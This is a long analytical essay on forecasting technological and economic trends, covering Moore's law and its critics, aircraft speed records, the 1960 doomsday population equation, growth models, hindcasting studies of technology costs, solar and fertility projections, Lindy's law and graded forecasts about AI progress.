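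Computation per dollar has stayed closest to exponential growth. Rieber found that it was still growing exponentially in the early 2010s, after clock speeds had stalled, but warned that chips might soon have to leave many of their transistors switched off to avoid overheating. AI chips have kept improving since then, at a rate that depends on how precisely they calculate. The B200 does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic per second as the H100 of 2022 when both store numbers in 16 bits. At 4 bits, which is accurate enough for some AI work, it does about nine times as much as the H100 does at 16. The B200 draws up to 1,000 watts, compared with 700 for the H100. Large buyers negotiate their prices privately, so outsiders can only estimate the gain per dollar. If a B200 costs 50% more than an H100, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as it did two years earlier.

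### Kurzweil's succession of S-curves

Kurzweil, whose forecasts fit the charge of exponentialism best, agrees with his critics that individual technologies level off. But he argues that a long exponential consists of many S-curves, with each technology, or "paradigm", replacing the last. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he counts five paradigms in computing during the twentieth century: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He argues that the pressure to find a new paradigm grows as the current one nears its limits. Transistors, for example, arrived when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and still maintain the vacuum.

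Peter Denning and Ted Lewis defended a similar view in 2017 and explained why computing in particular should be able to keep switching technologies. The basic measure of computing performance is steps per second, and twice as many components can perform twice as many steps. A chip also consists of vast numbers of nearly identical parts, so engineers who find a way to shrink one can shrink them all. Cars have no such structure. About six doublings of the fuel efficiency of the best 2017 models would let a car travel 1,600 miles on a gallon of petrol, which no known technology could achieve.

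The move to several cores shows both the strength of their argument and one of its conditions. Suppose a tenth of a program has to run step by step, while the rest can be split among n cores. The whole program then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/n)

which never exceeds 10, however many cores there are. But if users give the extra cores more data to work on, and only the part that can be split grows, the amount of work done in the same time rises by a factor of 0.1 + 0.9n. With 1,000 cores that is about 900. Training neural networks consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, a task that splits well, so AI developers could benefit from parallel chips long after faster clocks were no longer available.

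Denning and Lewis add that a successor technology also needs buyers. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, so manufacturers need a rapidly growing market to pay for each new generation. In aviation, a faster engine was possible, but few customers wanted to pay for more speed, so the pressure to develop a successor, which Kurzweil relies on, disappeared.

The economist Arnold Kling sees no reason why a successor to shrinking chips, even if one arrives, should improve at the old rate. Kurzweil's forecast requires the cost of computing to keep halving on schedule after engineers can no longer shrink chips, and economists consider it dangerous to extrapolate a trend past a change in its cause. The aircraft records support Kling, since turbojets never came close to doubling their speed every three years, as early piston aircraft had.

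The history of chips since Kurzweil's essay also fits his account only partly. He expected flat integrated circuits to reach their limits in 10 to 15 years and three-dimensional computing to replace them. Manufacturers now stack memory in many layers, including in AI chips, but processors still do most of their calculating in a single layer of transistors. Computing has kept improving within his fifth paradigm, integrated circuits, for more than sixty years. If every change that keeps the trend going counted as a new paradigm, including the move to processors with several cores, no evidence could contradict the theory until growth stopped.

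### Tuomi's objection and Kurzweil's answer

A more basic objection is that the exponential never existed. Tuomi argues in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that Moore's law has no end in sight because "it never was valid". He says people kept changing what the law meant and chose data to fit.

In 1965 Moore expected the number of components on a chip, counted for the chips with the lowest cost per component, to double every year and reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years and began counting components on the most complex chips instead. By the 1980s people were describing Moore's law as a doubling of transistors every 18 months, and in the 1990s they applied the same 18 months to processor power and then to computing power per dollar. Over 30 years, a quantity that doubles every 18 months grows 32 times as much as one that doubles every two years.

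Tuomi also checks the calculation behind Moore's success in 1975. Moore calculated that chips had become about 20 times larger since 1959 and that smaller components had increased their density 32-fold, which together explained a 640-fold increase. He attributed a further factor of 100 to clever design, which brought the total to 64,000 components. But the chip he used as his example stored only 16,384 bits, and he plotted it on his own graph at about 32,000 components. Intel did not introduce a 64-kilobit memory chip until 1979.

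Still, if chips had 32,000 components in 1975, Moore's forecast of about thousandfold growth over the decade was too high by a factor of two. The number of components had doubled nine times instead of ten, or once every 13 months. Tuomi himself says that chips had followed the predicted trend "relatively well" up to then. His case is stronger against the later versions of the law, and Mollick (2006) also finds that the law's actual performance doesn't justify the glowing praise for it.

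Kurzweil replied that if Tuomi were right, two of his own computers could never have existed. The first, which he had used at MIT in 1967, cost several million dollars and performed a quarter of a million instructions per second, while the second, which he had recently bought for $2,000, performed a billion. The comparison implies that computation per dollar rose several million times. But two points are not enough to determine the shape of the curve between them, and Tuomi had never claimed that growth was linear. Rieber suggests that the two men were partly arguing about the word "exponential", which Tuomi used to mean a constant doubling time and Kurzweil used very loosely.

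The loose sense of "exponential" is often enough for forecasting AI. Predicting the particular year in which computers will become a thousand times cheaper requires a constant doubling time, but predicting whether they will do so within a few decades does not.

Tuomi mistakenly wrote that a tenfold error in estimates of the ultimate limits of chips would change the date when chips reach those limits by a few months at most. The date would shift by about five years, which is how long tenfold growth takes at one doubling every 18 months.

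### Growth faster than exponential

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) tests statistically whether the doubling time had been constant. Its six data series cover data storage, data transmission and calculation speed, each measured both in absolute terms and relative to cost. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century, so the technologies range from punch cards and mechanical calculators to optical discs and supercomputers.

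They fitted each series with the formula

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

where y is performance, t is time, and α and β set the starting level and the initial speed of growth. The parameter λ sets the shape. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by a constant amount each year until it reaches zero, at which point the formula gives infinite performance. The simple hyperbola is the case λ = −1.

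λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series, so Nagy and colleagues rejected the plain exponential. They could not reject super-exponential growth. A strict reading of Moore's law was therefore wrong about the long run because information technology's growth rate had been rising, whereas critics of the law usually have a slowdown in mind.

Denning and Lewis's figures also suggest that computing improved more slowly in the early twentieth century than later. They report that the fastest computers improved by a factor of 10¹² in the 50 years to 2015, and that Kurzweil's longer series improved by a factor of 10¹⁴ between 1900 and 2000. They give a doubling time of about 1.3 years for both, but this is correct only for the first. The second works out at 2.15 years. The comparison is rough because the two series measure different things.

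Nagy and colleagues' result does not establish that growth will keep accelerating. They also fitted two exponentials with different growth rates, joined at a break. After a penalty for the extra parameters, this model did slightly better than the formula above in five of the six series, but the differences were too small to decide between the two models. Progress may have accelerated continuously, or it may have switched once from a slow exponential to a fast one. The two curves nearly coincide over the period with data and diverge greatly afterwards. The dates at which the fitted formula reaches infinity were too uncertain to be useful.

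Their choice of data also makes a plateau hard to see. They kept only the measurements that beat every earlier one, which is sensible when many historical figures are missing. But a technology that has stopped improving sets no new records, so a plateau adds no points to the data. A list of airspeed records likewise has no entries after 1976. The researchers also tested their curves only on the data they had used to fit them, so the good fit was not evidence that the curves could forecast.

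Stine's speed curve was also super-exponential. By 1961 it had all the features that Kurzweil later pointed to in computing (a long history, several changes of technology and shrinking doubling times), but it still failed within a decade.

### How the choice of case decides the verdict

The histories of aircraft speed and computer hardware can each show a plateau or continued growth, depending on what is measured. Speed records levelled off around 1939 for piston aircraft, in the 1960s for jets and in 1969 for crewed spacecraft. If uncrewed spacecraft count, the record was still rising in 2024, when the Parker Solar Probe passed the Sun at about 430,000 mph, mostly because the Sun's gravity had pulled it in. In computing, a critic can cite clock speed as evidence of a plateau, while Kurzweil can cite computation per dollar as evidence of continued growth, and both measures accurately describe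 the same chips.

The more narrowly a technology is defined, the sooner its growth ends. The claim that single technologies level off is about as well supported as any in this debate, and Kurzweil agrees with it. But it is weak evidence about a broad measure such as computation per dollar, which can keep rising if another technology takes over. Computing and aviation differed in whether one did. When clock speeds stopped rising, chipmakers already knew how to put more cores on a chip, and customers had work for them. Aircraft engineers also had alternatives when turbojets reached their limit, first rockets and later scramjets, but hardly anyone wanted to pay for a faster crewed aircraft.

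We cannot estimate how often successors arrive from only two cases. Aircraft and computers are also not a random sample, because people remember them for their spectacular growth and tend to forget technologies that stalled early. To estimate the odds, researchers would have to choose many technologies without regard to how they turned out, then check forecasts against later data.

The histories are more useful for suggesting questions about AI. If current methods of building AI reach a limit, further growth would depend on whether researchers have another method ready and whether customers will still pay for the next improvement. Demand for AI may differ from demand for faster aircraft, because each doubling of flight speed saved travellers fewer hours, whereas AI that could do more kinds of work would attract new buyers. The aircraft records don't show whether AI researchers will find the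 next method.

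## World population and economic output

World population is the historical curve that most resembles an intelligence explosion. Population may have sped up its own growth, since more people had more ideas and those ideas helped to feed more people, whereas aircraft and computers improved because engineers worked on them. World population grew super-exponentially for centuries, until its growth rate stopped rising in the 1960s.

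### The 1960 doomsday equation

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published an article in Science that gave doomsday a date: Friday, 13 November 2026. They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted them with a hyperbola:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

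N is the number of people and t is the year. The formula reaches infinity at t = 2026.87, in mid-November 2026. The fit had a margin of error of ±5.5 years. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, explains the exact day as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

Because the exponent is almost 1, the percentage growth rate rises roughly in proportion to the population. The table compares the formula's population figures with the actual ones, in billions.

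| Year | 1900 | 1960 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 26.6 |
| Actual | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 7.9 |

The formula's estimate was 8 percent too low for 1960 and more than three times too high for 2020. The predicted doomsday has now passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) reports that researchers marked the date with a conference in Vienna.

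Von Foerster and his colleagues' forecast of an infinite population applied only if population kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They did not expect that outcome, and they used the forecast to argue for cutting the birth rate by about half. But they took the formula's predictive power seriously, calculating that Charlemagne could have used it to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, given the population figures of their day.

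Yakovenko's newer fit contradicts this. Using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, he finds that the hyperbola holds only from about 1700 to 2000. Growth before 1700 was also super-exponential, but so much slower that extrapolating it gives an infinite population in 3130. A forecaster in 1700 would have put doomsday eleven centuries too late. Yakovenko attributes the change of pace to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, which nobody could have foreseen from the earlier population figures.

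His own forecast may be no better. He adds a term that keeps the formula from reaching infinity, and gets a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The term has no basis in births or deaths. The world had 8.06 billion people in 2023 and was adding about 70 million a year. At that pace, the population would pass his peak by 2026.

### More people, more ideas

In most animal species, crowding slows population growth because the animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that a larger human population grows faster because people, who can communicate, act more like a single coalition playing against nature, and the coalition becomes more effective as it grows.

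The economist Michael Kremer turned this into a model with two assumptions. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, first assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something. Any number of people can use an invention once it exists, so technology improves faster in a larger population. The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus: whenever better technology raises income, people have more surviving children, until crowding on the land brings income per person back down. If A is the level of technology and P the population, the two growth rates are

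growth rate of A = g × P

growth rate of P = (g / s) × P

Here g is each person's inventiveness, and s is land's share of output, which measures how strongly crowding lowers income. With a land share of one third, doubling the level of technology lets the population grow eightfold. The second equation gives the hyperbola because the growth rate is proportional to the population.

Kremer's data roughly fit. Population grew by 0.25 percent a year after 1500, when there were 425 million people, and by 2.0 percent a year in the 1960s, when there were 3 billion. The population had risen sevenfold and its growth rate eightfold. The fit is much looser for shorter periods, since wars and plagues repeatedly stopped growth.

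He also compared societies that had lost contact with one another when the seas rose at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa together had the most people and the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, then Australia, then Tasmania. The model predicts this order, and the evidence doesn't depend on ancient growth rates. But it comes from only a handful of regions, which also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming.

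### How the loop broke

Kremer's loop works only if extra output leads to more people, and this link began to fail in the 1960s. If the population growth rate had kept rising in proportion to population, it would have reached about 3 percent a year in the 1980s. In Kremer's figures, it was 1.8 percent, lower than in the 1960s.

Kremer explains the change by dropping the assumption that population adjusts immediately. When technology improves faster than the population can grow, income per person rises. Above some level of income, people choose to have fewer children as they get richer, so further progress raises income without increasing the population.

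The demographer Dalkhat Ediev, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, says the rapid population growth of recent centuries came mainly from a fall in deaths, especially of children. Once few children died, further declines in child deaths could add little to growth. In surveys, people almost everywhere say they want about two children. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

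No shortage of food or space caused this. Biology would eventually have stopped the hyperbolic growth. Scott Alexander's essay *1960* points out that people can multiply only so fast, even with unlimited food. To follow the formula after 2002, the population would have had to grow by more than 4 percent a year, about the fastest any country has sustained through births alone. But the growth rate had started falling more than thirty years earlier.

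Alexander dates the break to 1961, which is early even for the growth rate. The population itself stayed ahead of the formula for another three decades. Umpleby's 1987 follow-up in Science, listed on Umpleby's website, was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, reports that the population was still ahead in 1994. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), notes that the formula did better in the 1970s and 1980s than most demographers.

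So the forecast was most successful after its mechanism had failed. Judged by population size alone, it still seemed on track, but the growth rate no longer matched it. Demographers had known for decades that birth rates fall as countries grow richer, which was the right reason to reject the hyperbola, but many still underestimated the next thirty years of growth.

### Roodman's model of world output

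Economic growth doesn't necessarily slow when population growth does, since people can become richer. David Roodman, an adviser at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), therefore modelled gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series begins in 10,000 BCE or earlier.

A simple hyperbola leaves out random shocks such as wars, plagues and lucky inventions. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, models output with such shocks included. The paper estimates how the expected growth rate changes with the level of output and how large the shocks tend to be, then calculates the probabilities of different future paths from any starting point. Starting from output in 2019, nearly all the paths reach infinity, half of them by 2047. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of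 economic growth*, a post by one of his colleagues, restates the result in finite terms, as an even chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2043. At that rate output would double in less than three years, compared with 23 years at the roughly 3 percent growth of recent decades.

Roodman calls the model's prediction of an inevitable explosion implausible, but doesn't think this discredits the method. If the model also allows growth to use up natural resources, output never becomes infinite, and an explosion can turn into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy is unstable over the long run, and writes in his July 2020 draft that the model's good fit to the past doesn't necessarily mean growth is destined to rise. Roodman (2026), the version posted in May, keeps the median date of 2047 and reports that most of the historical figures fall between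 the 40th and 60th percentiles of what the model would have predicted.

That fit is perhaps suspiciously close, because with good forecasts only a fifth of outcomes should fall in so narrow a band. The model has more trouble explaining the steady growth of recent decades, as Roodman acknowledges in his 2020 paper. Output is its only variable, so it cannot represent the fall in fertility. It treats recent growth as a run of bad luck that should soon end, whereas Kremer's account gives a lasting reason for it.

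### How much the ancient data can show

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2020 that population figures for most of history are too unreliable to establish that growth accelerated smoothly. Many are little better than guesses, and without them the case for hyperbolic growth rests largely on the few centuries around the Industrial Revolution. A single jump from slow to fast growth would explain those centuries about as well.

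Figures for world output are even weaker. The estimates of income per person that DeLong (1998) uses begin in 1820. According to Hanson (2000), DeLong inferred earlier incomes from population growth, using a relation between the two that seemed to hold from about 1850 to 1950. If that relation was different in ancient times, the output figures are wrong, and no independent record exists to correct them. Figures derived this way can't be strong evidence about how population and output affected each other.

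Even allowing for this criticism, population growth sped up greatly. In Kremer's series, population grew from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 170 million in the year 1, an average of 0.04 percent a year. If the 10,000 BCE figure is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the average still lies between 0.01 and 0.06 percent. From 1700 to 1960 it was about 0.6 percent. The ancient data can't show whether growth sped up continuously, as a feedback loop would suggest, or in a few jumps. Hanson favors jumps and describes the same history as a series of exponential periods, each much faster than the last.

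As with Nagy and colleagues' computing data, the choice between the two matters mainly for forecasts, because two or three past jumps would be very weak evidence of when the next one will come.

### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs in modern statistics instead. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, he considered what the economy should look like if computers were about to cause runaway growth. That depends on how easily computers can replace other inputs. If they can easily replace workers, firms will use ever more computing as it gets cheaper, and the share of income going to the owners of capital will rise towards 100 percent. Growth will then accelerate, because people can accumulate capital much faster than they can raise workers.

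This gave him about half a dozen tests. He checked, for example, whether productivity and wages were growing faster and faster, whether capital was growing faster relative to output, and whether capital's share of income was rising. He also checked whether consumers spent a growing share of their money on the goods that computers made cheaper. Only two tests passed. Capital's share of income was rising, and so was information technology's share of capital, but both were rising so slowly that the threshold would be on the order of a century away. Nordhaus concluded in both the 2015 and 2021 versions that the singularity was not near.

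His approach improves on curve fitting because it tests the proposed mechanism and can show whether a step is missing. A similar test of population growth in 1970 would have shown that rising incomes no longer led to larger families. But the published tests predate ChatGPT, so they don't cover any effects AI has had since 2022. Such tests may also detect an explosion late. If growth takes off only once AI can do nearly all research, national statistics could look ordinary until shortly before that point. A negative result is good evidence that an explosion was not already under way, but weaker evidence about the following decades.

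### Whether AI would restore the loop

Critics of explosion forecasts can cite the doomsday equation as a precedent. It rested on a far longer historical record than any AI trend, had a plausible mechanism and predicted successfully for thirty years, yet it failed because of a factor it didn't include. The economist Javier Birchenall, writing in Science for the anniversary, draws this lesson for AI. According to the Tiroler Tageszeitung, he thinks current rates of progress may be real and important without putting the world on a path to endlessly accelerating growth.

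Proponents accept that the loop broke and argue that AI could repair it. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that AI could turn money into researchers, which rising incomes no longer do. Extra output would pay for more chips, the chips would run more AI researchers, and their ideas would raise output again. A human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and train, whereas a company can run another copy of an AI system as soon as it has the hardware. Better software also adds researchers without new hardware. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that the amount of AI labour is available computing power multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it.

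This argument can also explain why growth has been steady for so long. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* observes that in the most plausible models ideas get harder to find, so even constant growth requires an ever larger population. Someone who believes these models should not be surprised that growth hasn't increased since 1880. The same models produce super-exponential growth if more output leads to more people, or to machines that do the same work. A century of steady growth is weak evidence against an AI explosion because this feedback was absent.

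For the proponents to be right, AI has to replace researchers almost completely. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, and nothing could substitute for it, the number of human researchers would soon limit the pace of research. The AI workforce also has to grow at least as fast as ideas become harder to find, and whoever controls the extra output has to keep spending it on AI research. Population growth slowed because parents who could afford more children chose not to have them. Companies have a stronger reason to reinvest, because their competitors do, but they can't do it indefinitely without profits, and governments can intervene.

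The critics need one of these links to fail early. World population has grown by 5 billion since 1960, even though its growth rate peaked in that decade. If AI's loop broke in the same way, progress would stop accelerating but could continue for decades at the speed it had reached. Whether AI would still overtake people depends on how capable the systems were when the loop broke, which can't be estimated from the history of population.

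## How trend forecasts have fared

Hindcasting tests trend forecasts more broadly than any single history can. Researchers forecast many technologies, using only the data available at some past date for each, and compare the forecasts with what happened. The results show whether people who extend trends are usually too optimistic or too cautious.

### Tests on dozens of technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran this test on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They had 10 to 39 years of inflation-adjusted unit costs for each technology. For each year, they fitted a formula to the earlier costs and used it to predict the later ones.

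Their six formulas included a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage every year, and Wright's law, in which it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. A formula from Nordhaus that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

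Errors grew with the forecast horizon. The square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, rose by about 0.025 for each additional year. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of a factor of about five.

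Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a simpler method on 53 technologies. They started from the latest cost and extended the average yearly change over the previous five years. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead. They also derived how large the errors should be if costs follow a steady trend plus random yearly shocks. If m is the number of past yearly changes used and t the number of years ahead, the average squared error is

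(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (t + t²/m)

The unit is the technology's usual yearly fluctuation, squared. The term t is there because random shocks accumulate. The term t²/m comes from misjudging the trend itself, since a slightly wrong slope leads further astray every year. The first factor corrects for estimating the size of the fluctuations from only a few years. Taking the square root gives the typical error, in yearly fluctuations:

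| Years ahead | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using 5 past changes | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.1 |
| Using 16 past changes | 1.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 7.2 |

The actual squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted, because good years for a technology tend to follow other good years. They grew with the forecast horizon as predicted.

The direction of forecast errors matters more to the charge of exponentialism than their size. If exponential trends usually flattened within a decade, forecasts that extended them would regularly overestimate progress. Farmer and Lafond found no statistically significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. At longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast, although fewer technologies had records long enough to include. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that trends tend to break soon after forecasters extrapolate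 them.

They also forecast the future cost of solar modules. Modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the cost had been falling by about 10 percent a year, which implies about 25 cents in 2025. Their error formula puts the 95 percent range for that year at roughly 5 cents to $1.20, which is so wide that the forecast would have been hard to refute. Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for about 10 cents in 2025, so the trend underestimated the decline. Part of the gap reflects a price war. Infobae's *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031* (2026) reports an estimate that more than 90 percent of Chinese makers of solar components are losing money.

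### Which technologies end up in the data

Both studies probably make trends look more reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose full records showed no statistically significant improvement. A forecaster at the start of those records could not have known which ones to remove. The 13 included nuclear electricity in the United States, whose cost had roughly doubled or tripled.

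The remaining series exist because somebody thought they were worth recording. Much of the chemical data comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so those series stop just before the oil price quadrupled in 1973 and 1974 and made many chemicals more expensive to produce. Nagy and colleagues included whatever data they could find, and they observe that annual production rarely fell much for any technology in their database. The database therefore leaves out most technologies that lost their customers, as faster aircraft did.

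Growing production may also explain why the cost trends lasted. In almost every case cumulative production rose exponentially, which makes Moore's law and Wright's law nearly indistinguishable. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from the two laws mostly miss in the same direction and by similar amounts. If production stopped growing, only Wright's law would predict slower progress. AI developers have also increased their inputs exponentially, so a steady AI trend can't show whether progress would continue at the same rate without that increase.

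Despite these weaknesses, trends can compare well with expert judgment. A study cited by Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* rates MIT Technology Review's predictions of breakthrough technologies as poor. It suggests watching for technologies that are already improving rapidly, as computer chips did for decades.

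### Solar power

The best-known series of projections that levelled off too early comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. Its annual *World Energy Outlook* includes a scenario for how much solar capacity the world will add each year. *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), published by the campaign group Greenpeace's outlet Unearthed, reports that the editions from 2002 to 2010 projected that 1 to 5 gigawatts would be added in 2015, when the world actually added about 50.

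The agency made the same mistake in later editions. In the main scenario of the 2015 edition, yearly additions stayed below their 2013 level until at least 2035, as pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* reports. In the 2018 edition, they declined steadily until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* found that the agency raised its starting point each year to match the latest figures, then drew a roughly flat line from there.

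The IEA replies that these scenarios are not forecasts and only show where existing policies would lead. This is partly fair, because a scenario without new subsidies will be too low if governments introduce them. But the agency has also had to raise its short-range forecasts. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021) found that the IEA had increased its forecast of wind and solar growth in 2021 by nearly 40 percent in a year, partly because the pandemic did less damage than expected.

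Growth in solar additions then slowed. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that additions rose by about 12 percent in 2025 and passed 600 gigawatts for the first time. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency expected them to fall from 634 gigawatts to 547, the first decline in over a decade. The research company BloombergNEF expected 556 gigawatts, down from the 649 it had forecast in August.

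Most of the decline comes from China, which installed over 60 percent of the world's new solar capacity in 2025. That June, the government replaced fixed prices for new plants with competitive auctions. Developers rushed to build before the change, and installations in the first nine months of 2026 were 55 percent lower than a year earlier.

Analysts disagree about whether growth in annual solar installations has paused or reached its limit. The consultancy GlobalData, quoted in pv magazine's *Global solar installations face first annual decline in eight years* (2026), blames policy changes in a few large markets and sees no weakening in solar's fundamentals. BloombergNEF's Jenny Chase thinks big markets are also becoming saturated, because power is worth little at midday, when every panel is producing it. In an interview excerpted in *Renewables Only Make Reliable Coal, Gas, and Nuclear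 More Costly* (2026), on the energysecurityfreedom blog, which is critical of renewables, she says her team's forecasts were significantly too high for the first time. For 2030, the IEA expects 632 gigawatts of additions, BloombergNEF expects 658, and the industry association SolarPower Europe expects 864.

If additions stay near 600 gigawatts, the plateau will be more than a hundred times as high as the one the IEA forecast in the 2000s. Someone who predicts a plateau every year will eventually be right, but deserves no credit if the predicted level was that far off. The IEA's critics were not entirely right either. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* claims that solar deployment grows at the same rate every year, but SolarPower Europe figures reported in RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established* (2026) show annual growth in installations falling from 85 percent in 2023 to 32 percent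 in 2024 and 12 percent in 2025.

Total solar capacity also keeps growing when yearly additions level off. The world had about 2,800 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the IEA forecasts another 3,600 between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). That averages 600 gigawatts a year, roughly the 2025 level, and would more than double the total.

### Birth rates

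Alexander ranks the United Nations third in a mock hall of fame for people who predicted S-curves too early. He says the UN looked at countries where birth rates were falling steadily and repeatedly predicted that the decline was about to slow.

The UN had built this expectation into its method. Its 2008 projections assumed that fertility in every country would eventually move towards 1.85 children per woman. Where fertility was already lower, it would rise by 0.05 every five years after a short transition. South Korea's rate instead fell from 1.19 in 2008 to 0.72 in 2023, then rose to 0.75 in 2024. In 2010 the UN replaced the fixed target with a statistical model, but the model still projected that very low rates would recover.

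Some countries' fertility rates did recover for a while. Italy's rose from 1.19 in 1995 to about 1.46 in 2010, so a 1995 forecast of a rebound would have looked right for fifteen years. By 2024 the rate had fallen back to 1.18. Alexander's criticism concerns countries where the rate kept falling, which leaves out those where the UN's assumption worked. The technology data has the same selection problem, but here it makes plateau forecasts look worse than they were.

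### The rule that a trend lasts as long again

When the cause of a trend is unknown, Alexander assumes by default that it will continue for about as long as it already has, a rule known as Lindy's law. He dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, so as of 2026 it should last about seven more years. He gives it a 22 percent chance of ending within two years.

The calculation treats the present as a random moment in the trend's life. The chance that a random moment falls in the first tenth of that life is one tenth, in the first half one half, and so on. A trend that has run for a years will last at least x more if those a years make up no more than a/(a + x) of its whole life, and the chance of that is

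a / (a + x)

With a = 7 and x = 2, the chance of surviving two more years is 7/9, so the chance of ending sooner is 1 − 7/9, or 22 percent. Other horizons follow in the same way:

| Further years | 1 | 2 | 7 | 21 | 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the trend has ended | 12.5% | 22% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

The median is therefore seven more years. Alexander also writes that the trend should continue for seven years "on average", but under this formula the average is infinite. The trend has a 1 percent chance of lasting at least another 693 years, and even longer durations are likely enough that the sum used to calculate the average grows without limit.

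The answer depends heavily on the start date, which Alexander admits is somewhat arbitrary. One candidate is 2012, when deep learning had its breakthrough in image recognition. Another is September 2024, when progress sped up on some measures and the first reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Start of the trend | Years by 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Median end |
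|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 | 12.5% | 2040 |
| 2019 | 7 | 22% | 2033 |
| 2024 | 2 | 50% | 2028 |

The rule doesn't specify which row to use or what counts as an ending. Alexander's derivation concerns the time until a trend "changes shape", and a trend can do that by accelerating. If the 2024 speed-up counts, the 2019 trend has already ended, but an acceleration doesn't support the critics' case.

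The assumption of a random moment is doubtful too. People who ask during the first half of a trend's life will underestimate how long it has left, and people who ask during the second half will overestimate it. If the questions arrive evenly over that life, the median is right half the time by construction. But people argue about a trend mostly once it has become spectacular. Clauser defended extrapolating aircraft speed in 1967, when the record had almost stopped rising.

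Forecasters of renewable energy could draw on more than the trend's age. By the end of 2025, yearly additions had set records for more than twenty years in a row. Under the rule, the chance of the run ending in 2026 would have been less than 5 percent, yet the IEA expects it to end that year. Anyone who knew about China's auctions had good reason to give a higher probability, but BloombergNEF's August estimate shows that knowing about them didn't guarantee a good forecast.

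The rule works best as a check on overconfidence in either direction. It is also a stronger assumption than it sounds. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would double 21 times in seven more years, growing by a factor of about two million.

### Forecasts about AI

Graded forecasts about AI have missed in both directions. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. When the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and it later put the figure at "more like 75%". At those rates, developments that the scenario places two years ahead would take between two years and eight months and a little over three years. By the group's own grading, the scenario was too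 fast, but by far less than Brooks's iPod forecast.

Participants in a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute made the opposite error, underestimating AI progress. They estimated how well AI would score by mid-2025 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Specialists gave a 21 percent chance to a result as good as the actual one, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, gave it 9 percent. Specialists gave AI a 9 percent chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The same participants overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

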